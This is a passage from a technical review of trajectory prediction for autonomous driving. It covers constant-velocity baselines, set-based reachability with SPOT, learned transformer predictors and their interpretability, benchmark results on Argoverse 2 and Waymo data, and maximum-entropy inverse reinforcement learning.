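| ETH-Uni | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| UCY-Uni | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Constant velocity has the lowest mean error in both comparisons, but its lead over the best networks depends heavily on the Hotel scene. Without that scene, constant velocity and RED are only about 0.01 m apart. Social GAN is more accurate than constant velocity in three of the five scenes. The results show that the networks added little, but they don't show that constant velocity is clearly better. Simple models were not always accurate either, since the constant-acceleration model had a mean error of 0.84 m.

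Schöller and colleagues then looked for the reasons, using RED and a small feed-forward network with two layers of artificial neurons, and starting with the Hotel scene. Most pedestrians there walk up or down the picture, while most in the other scenes walk across it. The networks had apparently learned the usual walking directions of the training scenes, which the researchers call an environmental prior. When they replaced absolute positions with movements from one step to the next, the small network's error in the Hotel scene fell from 1.59 m to 0.45 m. Randomly rotating the training data reduced it further, to 0.30 m. RED improved by the same amounts. But neither network's average error over the five scenes fell below 0.41 m, slightly above that of the constant-velocity model.

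Next, the researchers measured how strongly the forecast reacted to small changes in each past movement. The latest movement accounted for 68% of the total influence in the small network and 80% in RED, while the one before it accounted for only about 8% in each. Successive movements are so similar that the earlier ones add almost no information. Networks retrained on just the latest movement were as accurate as those with the full history.

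The most surprising result was that information about neighbouring pedestrians did not make the predictions more accurate. When the researchers gave the networks the past positions of each pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours, the error rose from 0.42 m to 0.47 m for the small network and from 0.41 m to 0.45 m for RED. When they gave the networks the neighbours' true future positions, which no real predictor could have, both errors were 0.44 m, still higher than without neighbours. In one case, the small network predicted that a pedestrian would walk straight into people who were standing still.

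Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions rarely affect pedestrians' paths much and are too complex to predict from past movement. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Both networks received the neighbours' positions as a plain list, and a network designed for interactions might use them better. Averaging over all pedestrians also hides the few who swerve to avoid somebody, and those cases may matter most for a self-driving car.

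### Later pedestrian models, and vehicles

Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with five networks from 2018 to 2022. With 20 forecasts per pedestrian, the best network, AgentFormer, had an ADE of 0.23 m. With a single forecast, none of the five beat constant velocity, which had an error of 0.52 m. The closest, Trajectron++, had an error of 0.56 m and typically took 131 milliseconds per scene, compared with 0.15 for constant velocity. The constant-velocity error is higher than in the 2019 study by Schöller and colleagues, perhaps because that study also counted pedestrians who left the scene after as few as two predicted steps.

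Much of the difference came from pedestrians who were standing still. The networks tended to predict that they would walk, while the constant-velocity model correctly predicted that they would stay in place. All the predictors, including constant velocity, failed when a pedestrian started or stopped walking, which is a problem for a car approaching someone at the kerb.

Newer networks have probably overtaken constant velocity, which once led on these scenes. *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) lists ADEs for the best of 20 forecasts that fall from 0.31 m for a 2022 model to 0.20 m for models from 2025 and 2026. *ART* (2026) also reports 0.20 m, compared with 0.28 m for constant velocity with random angles. With a single forecast, the network in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) has an ADE of 0.29 m, which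 is below both published figures for constant velocity, 0.39 m and 0.52 m.

The best-of-20 scores still overstate the networks' accuracy. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) gives the example of SingularTrajectory, a network with an ADE of 0.35 m on the ETH scene when only its best forecast is scored. The average over all 20 of its forecasts is 1.47 m, worse than the 0.58 m of a single constant-velocity forecast. However, averaging heavily penalizes a model that deliberately includes unlikely futures.

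Constant-velocity prediction can produce much larger errors for vehicles than for pedestrians. A car that brakes gently for a red light, at 2 m/s², is 36 m short of its predicted position after six seconds. A pedestrian who walks at 1.3 m/s and suddenly stops is only 6 m short after 4.8 seconds. Drivers also change speed for more reasons that a predictor could know about, such as lights, bends and queues. Schöller and colleagues suspected that interactions between vehicles would be easier to predict because roads are structured, and Uhlemann and colleagues expected constant velocity to do much worse in complex traffic.

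The Argoverse 2 results support this. In that dataset's deliberately difficult scenes, the constant-velocity model's final predicted position was almost four times as far from the true position as that of BANet's single forecast. Together with the experiments in which information about the map and other road users roughly halved the error for vehicles, these results support the premise that accurate prediction several seconds ahead requires information about the whole scene. The evidence is much weaker for pedestrians on open walkways.

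### Reachable sets

A physics-based model can also forecast everything that a road user could do, instead of what it will probably do. The reachable set at time t is

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀ and u(τ) ∈ U for all τ from 0 to t }

X₀ contains every starting state that fits the measurements, and U contains every acceleration the designers consider possible. If X₀ and U leave nothing out and the self-driving car's planned path never overlaps another road user's reachable set, the two cannot collide. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, contrast this approach with probabilistic methods, which can estimate the risk of a collision but cannot prove that a manoeuvre avoids one.

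In *SPOT*, Koschi and Althoff describe a free tool that computes reachable sets. They limit a car's acceleration to 8 m/s² in any direction, roughly what tyres can achieve on a good, dry road (a friction coefficient of 0.82 times gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s²).

A car travelling at 15 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² will move between 15 − 4 = 11 m and 15 + 4 = 19 m along its direction of travel in one second, a range of 8 m. In three seconds, it could cover 45 + 36 = 81 m under full acceleration. Under full braking, it would stop after 1.9 seconds and 14 m, and the model does not allow it to reverse. The range of possible positions after three seconds is therefore 67 m, before the software adds the length of the car.

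Traffic rules and further limits make the reachable set smaller. SPOT computes one set from the acceleration limit and another from the assumption that vehicles stay in permitted lanes, don't reverse, and have limited engine power and speed, then takes their overlap. Each set deliberately overestimates the possible movements, so the overlap still contains every movement that satisfies all the assumptions.

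Finally, SPOT removes the space directly around the self-driving car into which others may not lawfully merge. If both cars can brake equally hard, at rate a, the required distance between them is

(v_f² − v_p²)/(2a) + v_f · δ

where v_f is the speed of the car behind, v_p the speed of the car in front, and δ the reaction time of the car behind. For a self-driving car at 33 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a neighbour at 27 m/s may not move into the first 32 m ahead of it.

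In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) assume that above 7 m/s a car's maximum acceleration is inversely proportional to its speed. With this limit, the car in the example can cover 59 m in three seconds instead of 81 m. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and drivers exceed it by at most 20%, the car can cover only 50 m. Together, the two limits shorten the stretch of road it could occupy from 67 m to 36 m.

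### When the assumptions fail

The shorter stretch is reliable only if other road users obey the traffic rules it assumes. SPOT drops a traffic-rule assumption for any road user it detects breaking that rule. If an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, its predicted set grows to include the wrong side of the road, but only after the car has crossed. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and are 30 m apart at that point, SPOT detects the violation one second before they would collide.

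Koschi and Althoff accept this. They aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the self-driving car does not cause an accident, although another driver can still crash into it.

They checked the assumptions on four drives along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich in March 2019. The table shows how often their software had to loosen an assumption, as a share of its predictions for each kind of road user:

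| Assumption | Motor vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration at most 8 m/s² (pedestrians 1, cyclists 3.5) | 0.03% | 6.91% | 0.59% |
| Speed at most 70 m/s (pedestrians 2, cyclists 12) | 0% | 5.83% | 0.27% |
| At most 20% above the speed limit | 0.21% | – | – |
| No reversing | 2.01% | – | 0.27% |
| Stays on permitted lanes and roads | 2.27% | – | 31.07% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to noisy measurements or an incomplete map, such as one with no lane for a cyclist, rather than to reckless behaviour. One vehicle seemed to accelerate at more than 14 m/s², which was almost certainly a measurement error. A proof that assumes correct input doesn't cover such errors, so the guarantee depends on the sensors and the map as much as on the drivers. Pedestrians who break into a run are a real exception, because 2 m/s is only a brisk walk.

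In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, the actual movements always stayed inside the predicted sets. However, this sample is too small to show how often the assumptions fail in rare emergencies, which the guarantee is meant to cover.

### Why worst-case prediction makes a car timid

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which is 60 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. The turn takes three seconds. At constant velocity, the oncoming car would cover 45 m in that time, leaving room for the turn. If the prediction applies only the acceleration limit, the oncoming car could cover 81 m, so the self-driving car has to wait. If the prediction also applies the engine and speed limits, the oncoming car could cover only 50 m, and the self-driving car may go. A car that uses set-based prediction therefore makes progress by assuming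 that other drivers obey the rules. The weaker that assumption, the more often the car waits, even though hardly any driver would accelerate flat out towards a turning car.

The problem grows with the horizon, and Koschi and Althoff recommend SPOT only for short horizons. They suggest planning several seconds ahead with a forecast of likely behaviour, and using reachable sets to check only the first part of the plan while the car is driving.

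Researchers disagree about how serious a problem this conservatism is. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) says that worst-case methods tend to be too conservative and can leave the planner without a usable path. Koschi and Althoff maintain that their sets are not overly conservative. On the drives near Munich, a planner with a three-second horizon found a collision-free path in all but a few situations. In one of the exceptions, the software had no information that the self-driving car had right of way, so the set predicted for an oncoming car covered the self-driving car's lane.

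The drives only partly support this reply. The test car predicted other road users live, but the planner ran afterwards on the recordings, because the authorities had not yet approved its use on the road. The results show that a safe path usually existed from wherever the car was, but not how smoothly or quickly it would have driven following those paths, since each cautious decision would have changed what came next.

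Planning for hidden road users makes the caution worse. The 2020 software adds an imaginary vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian at every edge of the visible area where one could emerge. On the four drives, these outnumbered the real road users it detected. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses the car's earlier observations to reduce the number of dangers to consider. If a side street was empty a moment ago and a parked van now hides it, any car there must have entered since, so it can't yet have reached the junction at full speed. The self-driving car can then pass the van faster without giving up its guarantee.

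Uncertainty about the motion model itself is harder to handle. Das and Ornik consider a small vehicle whose response to steering and acceleration is known only to within 10 to 18%. Computing the full reachable set for the next 1.65 seconds took 0.46 seconds, too slow for frequent replanning around several vehicles. Their shortcut computes only how far the vehicle could move in one direction, such as towards the self-driving car, and takes 0.15 seconds. In their tests, this distance was up to 4.8% shorter than the one from the full calculation. A planner that uses the shortcut may therefore miss a small part of where the vehicle could go, and it loses the strict guarantee.

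## Pattern-based prediction learned from recorded traffic

A pattern-based model forecasts a lane change from recordings of other lane changes, without a hand-written equation. Early models matched a car's movement to a few typical trajectories or named manoeuvres, and engineers could interpret them almost as easily as a kinematic model. The networks that lead today's benchmarks learn millions of weights from recorded traffic. They are far more accurate than the early models, but engineers cannot trace how they reach a forecast.

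### Prototype trajectories and named manoeuvres

One early method groups recorded trajectories by similarity and keeps a typical trajectory, called a prototype, for each group. The k-means algorithm starts with k prototypes, assigns each recording to the nearest one, replaces each prototype with the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software then finds the prototype closest to the car's movement so far and predicts that the car will follow the rest of that prototype.

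The result depends on how the software measures distance. If it compares positions second by second, two cars that make the same left turn at different speeds will seem far apart. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the time axis to find the best match, so the two turns count as similar. Karle cites a comparison at intersections in which dynamic time warping did better than Euclidean distance. In another, covering intersections and highways, the best measure was the modified Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the points on one path lie from the nearest points on the other.

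An engineer can draw all the prototypes on a map and see everything the model could predict. The model can't forecast a manoeuvre that is missing from a junction's prototypes, such as a car beginning to turn and then stopping for a pedestrian. Blending several prototypes according to how well each fits gives more variety, but can average two manoeuvres into an implausible path.

Manoeuvre classifiers start from a list of named manoeuvres. A support vector machine, for example, can learn to detect lane changes from two measurements, such as a car's distance from the lane centre and its sideways speed. It finds the boundary that separates recorded lane changes from ordinary driving with the widest margin, and with only two measurements, that boundary can be plotted on a two-dimensional graph.

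A hidden Markov model also accounts for time. It treats the manoeuvre as a hidden state and learns two tables from recordings, one giving the probability of switching from each manoeuvre to another and the other giving the probability of each observation during each manoeuvre. The software then updates its estimate of the manoeuvre much as the interacting multiple model does.

Suppose one driver in twenty is about to change lanes. Drivers about to change lanes drift towards the lane marking in 60% of time steps, and other drivers in 10%. If we ignore switches between manoeuvres, the probability of a lane change rises from 5% to 24% after one step with drift, 65% after two and 92% after three. If the model wrongly predicts a lane change, an engineer can trace the error to these few numbers.

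The model is simple because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. It therefore can't distinguish a driver who has hesitated for five seconds from one who has just arrived, unless the designer adds a separate state for hesitation. It also outputs only a manoeuvre label, so the software needs another step to work out where the car will be.

Interaction between road users is the biggest obstacle for manoeuvre-based methods. With three possible manoeuvres each, eight road users have 3⁸ = 6,561 joint states, and a table of the probabilities of switching between those states would have about 43 million entries. Karle judges these methods reliable only in a narrow range of situations, because a few manoeuvres can't cover the variety of road traffic. In *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe these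 early learned methods as highly interpretable and fast to compute, but dependent on hand-made features and poor at generalising.

### Inside a present-day predictor

Modern predictors replace the hand-made features and named manoeuvres with an encoder, which turns the scene into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into trajectories. Some designs draw the scene as an image from above, but the pixel grid blurs fine detail. *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear trend towards vectors instead. Each lane becomes a chain of short lines, and each road user becomes a sequence of positions, speeds and headings.

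*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026), for example, presents a transformer, a type of network built around attention, that cuts each track into 1.5-second pieces. It then shifts and rotates each piece to end at the origin and point along the x-axis, so the same left turn has nearly the same numbers at any junction. A small network compresses the piece into 24 numbers, called a motion code. A second network can redraw the piece from its code with an average error of 0.02 m for a stationary road user and 0.16 m for a very sharp turn.

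The predictor expands the latest code into a vector of 128 numbers, the road user's hidden state. Attention then updates this state with information from the rest of the scene. For a car with hidden state h, and other elements with states hⱼ, the basic calculation is

q = W_q h, kⱼ = W_k hⱼ, vⱼ = W_v hⱼ

αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

new h = h + Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The three matrices W are learned, and d is the length of q. The attention weight αⱼ determines how much element j contributes. If a lane, a cyclist and a parked van have scores q·k/√d of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network also includes each element's distance, direction and relative heading in k and v, so a cyclist ahead contributes differently from one behind.

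MoCAR runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It applies them first to the car's own past, then to nearby parts of the map, and then to nearby road users. It repeats this sequence in several layers.

The network needs six different starting points to produce six different futures from one history. Many leading predictors use learned vectors called queries, one for each mode. Each query replaces h in the attention calculation and is used to gather the information for one trajectory. MoCAR more simply adds one of six learned vectors to the car's hidden state.

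For each mode, MoCAR then predicts the next motion code and decodes it into 1.5 seconds of path. It moves its frame of reference to the end of that path, gathers the lanes and road users near that point, and predicts the next code. Four codes cover the six-second horizon of Argoverse 2.

Waymo's researchers use a decoder that resembles a language model. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a network that chooses each small movement from a fixed vocabulary, with probability

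p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Πₜ Πₘ p(aₜᵐ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

S is the scene, aₜᵐ is the movement of road user m at step t, and Aₜ contains the movements of all modelled road users at that step. Each movement depends on the earlier movements of all these road users, so one predicted car can brake in response to another. The researchers draw 64 futures this way and group them into 12 trajectories with probabilities.

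Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the error. If the loss counted all six of MoCAR's modes, they would all move towards the average of the possible futures. Instead, the software finds the mode k\* closest to what happened and counts only its error:

k\* = argminₖ Σₜ ‖ŷₜᵏ − yₜ‖

L = Σₜ ‖ŷₜᵏ\* − yₜ‖₁

If a driver turned left, this loss corrects only the mode closest to that turn. A mode that went straight on stays available for recordings in which the driver did so. A separate loss trains the probabilities πₖ:

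−log Σₖ πₖ exp(−τdₖ)

Here dₖ is the distance between the end of trajectory k and the true final position, and τ sets how quickly the credit falls with distance. If three modes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 end 6 m, 1 m and 9 m from the true position, and τ = 1 per metre, the loss is 2.6. Swapping the probabilities of the first two modes would reduce the loss to 1.4.

When a model predicts several road users at once, its designer must also decide what counts as the best mode. In examples from *IMR* (2026), choosing the best trajectory for each road user separately gave diverse forecasts, but often of the wrong length, while choosing the best future for the whole scene made the modes collapse, and none of them matched what had happened. Combining the two approaches improved the average Brier-minFDE on the Argoverse 2 multi-agent benchmark by 0.06 m over the previous best method.

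### Why an engineer can't read the result

This network is hard to interpret because the numbers it computes between input and output have no agreed meaning, even though every operation is ordinary arithmetic and Xu and colleagues have published their code.

In a hidden Markov model, one number is the probability of a lane change, whereas a transformer spreads all its information about a car over the 128 numbers in the car's hidden state. Attention multiplies a hidden state by learned matrices before using it, so an engineer could rotate all the hidden states, thoroughly mixing the 128 numbers, and adjust the matrices to keep the attention weights exactly the same. Training therefore does little to make any single number stand for "this car will give way".

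One element can also influence another indirectly. Suppose car B brakes for a cyclist and car A is following car B. The first layer can mix information about the cyclist into B's hidden state, and the second can pass it on to A. Car A's attention weight on the cyclist could be zero in both layers, even though the cyclist is the reason for A's forecast. With 50 elements in the scene, three layers and eight heads per layer, there are 50² · 8³, or about 1.3 million, routes by which one element can affect another.

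The loss measures only how well the forecast fits the recorded motion, so two networks that make the same forecast from different cues have the same loss. One might predict that a car will wait because a pedestrian is standing at the crossing, and the other because most cars in the recordings waited at junctions of that shape. The pedestrian networks that had apparently learned the usual walking directions of their training scenes are a real example.

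Making the network smaller doesn't make it much easier to interpret. MoCAR has 6.3 million weights, and even a deliberately small predictor with two transformer layers, described in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026), has 120,894. Some designers instead add to the network. *PanguMotion* (2026) inserts a block from a pre-trained language model into a predictor, so some of its weights come from training on text.

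Hagedorn and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that vectors make a system more explainable than images do, because each vector belongs to a known object, and that attention can help for the same reason. An attention weight shows how much an object contributed at one step, but it has the same limits as highlighting a road user. It also doesn't show what information that object's hidden state already included from other objects.

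When Xu and colleagues plotted the motion codes of 50,000 track segments in two dimensions, segments with similar speeds and turning angles lay close together, and pedestrians and cyclists mostly lay apart from vehicles. The plot shows that the codes describe how something moved, but it doesn't explain why the network expects a particular movement next.

### Accuracy on Argoverse 2

The table shows how much accuracy the networks gained. "One forecast" and "best of six" are final displacement errors after six seconds, and the miss rate uses the benchmark's 2 m limit.

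| Model | Year | One forecast | Best of six | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | – | 17.44 m | – | – |
| Nearest neighbour | – | 11.71 m | 4.94 m | 60% |
| Recurrent network, one car's history | – | 8.28 m | – | – |
| WIMP (early attention network) | 2020 | 7.71 m | 2.90 m | 42% |
| BANet | 2022 | 4.61 m | 1.36 m | 19% |
| QCNet | 2023 | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 16% |
| DeMo | 2024 | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 13% |
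| DONUT | 2025 | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 14% |
| MoCAR | 2026 | 4.08 m | 1.17 m | 13% |

The first five rows come from Wilson and colleagues and the last four from Xu and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues tested the first four methods only on vehicles, buses and motorcyclists in a preliminary version of the dataset, so the comparison with the later networks is approximate.

The nearest-neighbour method is the most interesting of the simple methods because an engineer can inspect the recordings behind each forecast. It reduces the constant-velocity error by a third, but its error is still almost three times MoCAR's. Adding a map in a simple way raised the nearest-neighbour error to 15.51 m and the recurrent network's to 12.71 m. Scene information therefore helps only if the model can use it well, which supports the claim that whole-scene prediction needs more than a simple learned model.

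The best-of-six error fell by more than half between WIMP and BANet, but has hardly changed since 2024. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) lists ten published networks with best-of-six errors between 1.24 m and 1.44 m. These differences are much smaller than the error of about 4 m when a network makes only one forecast.

The probabilities have not improved along with the trajectories either. MoCAR's average penalty in Brier-minFDE is 0.66 m, higher than BANet's 0.56 m. If the penalty were the same in every case, MoCAR would have given its best trajectory a probability of about 19%, barely above the one in six of an even split. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the scores only for ranking, not as calibrated probabilities, and that nobody has tested whether the scores suit a planner.

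Karle's dissertation criticises the top-ranked models in another competition, nuScenes, for miss rates above 10%. nuScenes is stricter than Argoverse 2 in one respect, since a trajectory counts as a miss if it strays more than 2 m from the truth at any point, while Argoverse 2 uses only the end point. The newest networks on Argoverse 2 still have miss rates above 10%.

Averages also hide where the misses occur. *UniTraj* (2024), a framework for comparing predictors across datasets, grades the difficulty of each case by the final error of a simple Kalman filter, because easy cases can drown out difficult ones. It also argues that rare types of trajectory can be more safety-critical. A planner particularly needs a good forecast when a car turns across another's path. Xu and colleagues separated out 3,007 recordings in which the road user turned by at least 45 degrees. QCNet missed 36% of these,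 DONUT 31% and MoCAR 28%, compared with 12 to 13% of the other recordings.

A predictor must also be fast. On a high-end graphics card, QCNet took 36 milliseconds per scene, MoCAR 67 and DONUT 127. A module that updates ten times per second has 100 milliseconds for each update, and the car's computer must also run other tasks.

### Larger networks and more data

Waymo's study gives the strongest evidence that size matters. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 versions of one network, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on 447,000 hours of human driving. The networks received five seconds of history and forecast the next eleven for eight road users. As the researchers spent more computation on training, the loss fell steadily, approximately as

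L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that more computation can't lower. Displacement errors fell too.

The best number of weights grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of training computation. With ten times as much computation, the best network would have about 4.3 times as many weights and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best forecasting networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. The researchers suspect that rare driving situations make data more valuable than network size, and they note that small networks are easier to run in a car.

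They then adapted the networks to drive a simulated car along a given route. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also became rarer with more computation, so the gains extended beyond displacement errors. However, this measure mixes crashes with differences in driving style. The comparison also covers a single family of networks, so it doesn't show that a compact model of another design would do worse.

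*Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) suggests that good design can partly make up for a smaller network. Its network, EP, describes each trajectory with a few polynomial coefficients instead of a long list of points. EP has 345,000 weights, while QCNet has about 7.6 million. The researchers trained both on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with five seconds of history and tested them on a horizon of 4.1 seconds. With a single forecast, both networks' predictions ended about 2.2 m from the true position. With six forecasts, the error was 0.80 m for EP and 0.70 m for QCNet.

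QCNet was at a disadvantage in this test because the researchers' computers lacked the memory for full scenes, so its input was limited to the 50 road users and 80 map elements closest to the self-driving car. When both networks were trained and tested on Argoverse 2, QCNet led more clearly, with errors of 2.30 m against 2.83 m for one forecast and 0.70 m against 0.92 m for six. Given these results, the case that accurate prediction needs a large model is weaker than it appears from the leaderboards. But the smaller network isn't interpretable either, because nobody can follow 345,000 weights.

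### Failure outside the training data

A benchmark usually gives a network an advantage by testing it on recordings from the same cities, sensors and selection process as its training data. Karle's figure of a 78% rise in displacement error comes from a 2021 bachelor's thesis at his university that tested Trajectron++ and a network with an external memory on three datasets without this advantage. A student thesis on two older networks would be weak evidence by itself, but later studies have found similar effects.

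Yao and colleagues trained networks on Waymo's recordings and tested them on Argoverse 2, after converting both datasets to the same format. With six forecasts, QCNet's average displacement error rose by 102% and its final displacement error by 74%. For the best version of EP, the increases were 70% and 49%.

The researchers had expected training on the larger Waymo dataset to make the networks more robust. But when EP trained on Waymo's recordings and predicted Argoverse 2's, the average error of its single forecast rose by 78%, whereas it hardly changed when EP trained on Argoverse 2 and predicted Waymo.

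They suggest two reasons. The first is that Waymo's researchers had selected recordings in which something difficult happens after the first second, so extending the history to five seconds may have moved the difficult part into the input and left the networks with easier forecasts to learn from. The second is that Waymo's tracks are less noisy. Neither explanation has been tested in a controlled experiment yet, but both imply that the number of recordings matters less than what they contain.

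Xu and colleagues moved networks from Argoverse 2 to the first Argoverse dataset without retraining them. DeMo's best-of-six error rose from 1.17 m to 2.03 m and QCNet's from 1.29 m to 1.55 m, even though the horizon was three seconds instead of six, which should have made the task easier. MoCAR's error after the move was 1.24 m. The input was partly responsible, because the older dataset gives only two seconds of history and the software had to derive speeds and headings from positions. A car with different sensors would create similar difficulties.

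Even so, the transferred networks remained useful. With one forecast, their final errors were between 5.05 m and 5.70 m, compared with 7.89 m for a constant-velocity model on the same dataset's test recordings. The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues evaluated the networks on the validation recordings.

Opacity makes these failures harder to anticipate, though it doesn't cause them. If a nearest-neighbour method is applied to an unfamiliar roundabout, an engineer can see that the closest recording shows an ordinary junction. A transformer produces six smooth trajectories whether or not the road layout is familiar, so the engineer can't detect the mismatch from its output.

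### From sensors to driving

All these predictors receive a list of tracked objects, which leaves out much of what a camera records. A pedestrian's gaze or a driver's wave may reveal an intention, but neither appears in a list of positions and speeds. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this loss contributes to the floor in their scaling curve. End-to-end systems are meant to avoid it by training a single network to go from sensor data to driving.

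Hagedorn and colleagues distinguish three designs. A modular system trains perception, prediction and planning separately and passes readable results between them. A modular end-to-end system keeps these stages but trains them together, so training on planning errors can also adjust the weights for perception and prediction. A monolithic system is a single network with no clear boundaries between stages, and it may never produce a forecast for another road user. Hagedorn and colleagues consider the first two designs interpretable, but not the third.

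That judgement is too generous to the modular end-to-end design in some cases. Wang and colleagues describe a shift from connecting modules with trajectories, which people can read, to connecting them with hidden vectors. If a planner receives these vectors as well as the predicted trajectories, it may use information that the trajectories don't show. An engineer could then see a sensible forecast on the screen while the car acts on other information. Engineers could test for this by changing the displayed trajectory and checking whether the plan changes.

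Companies combine the approaches differently. The table shows what an engineer can check in each system. The entries for Waymo's research networks come from Baniodeh and colleagues, and the rest come from Abdel Madjid and colleagues.

| System | Input to the predictor | Readable results |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo research network, forecasting | tracked road users, road lines, traffic lights | the input; trajectories of eight road users |
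| Waymo research network, adapted for planning | the same, plus a route | the input; the car's own plan |
| Apollo (open-source driving software) | detected objects and lanes | the input; trajectories from several specialised predictors |
| Aurora (self-driving lorries) | sensor data | detected objects and their trajectories, with rule-based limits |
| Tesla | camera images | predicted trajectories |

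Waymo's adapted network shows that a little extra training can remove prediction as a separate output. The researchers first trained it to forecast the trajectories of eight road users, including the self-driving car, then briefly trained it to output a plan for that car alone. The second stage used less than a thousandth of the computation of the first, so the network presumably retained most of what it had learned about other drivers. But it no longer output their trajectories, so an engineer investigating a bad plan had no forecasts of the other cars' movements to check. The network still received a readable list of objects, so it was not a full sensor-to-driving system.

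Some researchers hope to restore readability through written explanations. Dai and colleagues review language-model predictors that write out their reasoning step by step before giving a trajectory, and consider this a new layer of transparency. Such models can also draw on general knowledge about traffic rules. However, they are slow, and a written explanation can hide an opaque computation, just as a readable manoeuvre label can.

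## Planning-based prediction from goals and costs

A planning-based model predicts a driver's movement by planning in the driver's place. If the driver probably wants to leave a roundabout at the next exit, the model plans a sensible path to that exit and predicts that the driver will follow a similar one. *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as planning on behalf of other road users, on the assumption that they behave rationally, meaning that they tend to reach their goals at low cost.

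Rudenko and colleagues assume purposeful, roughly optimal behaviour throughout their survey, because prediction would otherwise be much harder. Physics-based and pattern-based models leave this assumption implicit, while planning-based models include the goals and costs explicitly in the calculation, where an engineer can check them.

### Forward and inverse planning

Forward planning starts from a cost function written by a designer. Suppose a pedestrian wants to reach a bus stop across the road. Walking straight there takes 20 seconds, and using the zebra crossing takes 30. If the function assigns a cost of 0.1 to each second and adds 2 for crossing away from the zebra crossing, the direct path has a total cost of 4 and the zebra crossing route has a total cost of 3, so the model predicts that the pedestrian will use the zebra crossing. The designer has to guess the extra cost, and if it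 is set to 0.5 instead, the direct path's total falls to 2.5 and the model predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight across.

Rudenko and colleagues use the term "inverse planning" for methods that learn the costs from recorded movements. Other researchers also use it for inferring a person's goal from their movements when the costs are already known.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

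Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way to learn the costs. It works with rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. In the simplest version, the reward of a path ζ is a weighted sum of its features:

R(ζ) = θᵀf_ζ = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

The features f might be walking time in seconds and the number of times a pedestrian crosses the road away from the zebra crossing. The weights θ are unknown, and recorded behaviour alone doesn't determine them. For example, if all the weights are zero, every path is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

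Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by looking for a probability distribution over paths. They required its average features to equal the averages f̃ in the recordings:

Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃

Because the reward is linear in the features, any distribution that matches the averages gives the same average reward as the recorded behavior, whatever people's true weights are. Many distributions match the averages, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ). It spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preference that the data don't support.

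To find it, we attach a multiplier θ to the feature condition and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θᵀf_ζ + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θᵀf_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θᵀf_ζ) over all paths. Each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and paths with equal rewards are equally likely.

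The software then chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the average log-probability is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

which is the recorded features minus the features that the model expects. If the model expects more people to avoid the zebra crossing than the recordings show, training raises the penalty for doing so. It stops when the two averages match.

If 73% of pedestrians in the example use the zebra crossing where the detour takes 10 seconds, the difference in reward must be log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Weights of 0.1 per second and 2 for crossing elsewhere would fit, but so would 0 and 1. A second road with a 20-second detour, where only half use the zebra crossing, rules out the second pair. With the fitted weights, crossing elsewhere is as unattractive as 20 extra seconds of walking. On a third road with a 30-second detour, the model predicts that 27% will use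 the zebra crossing.

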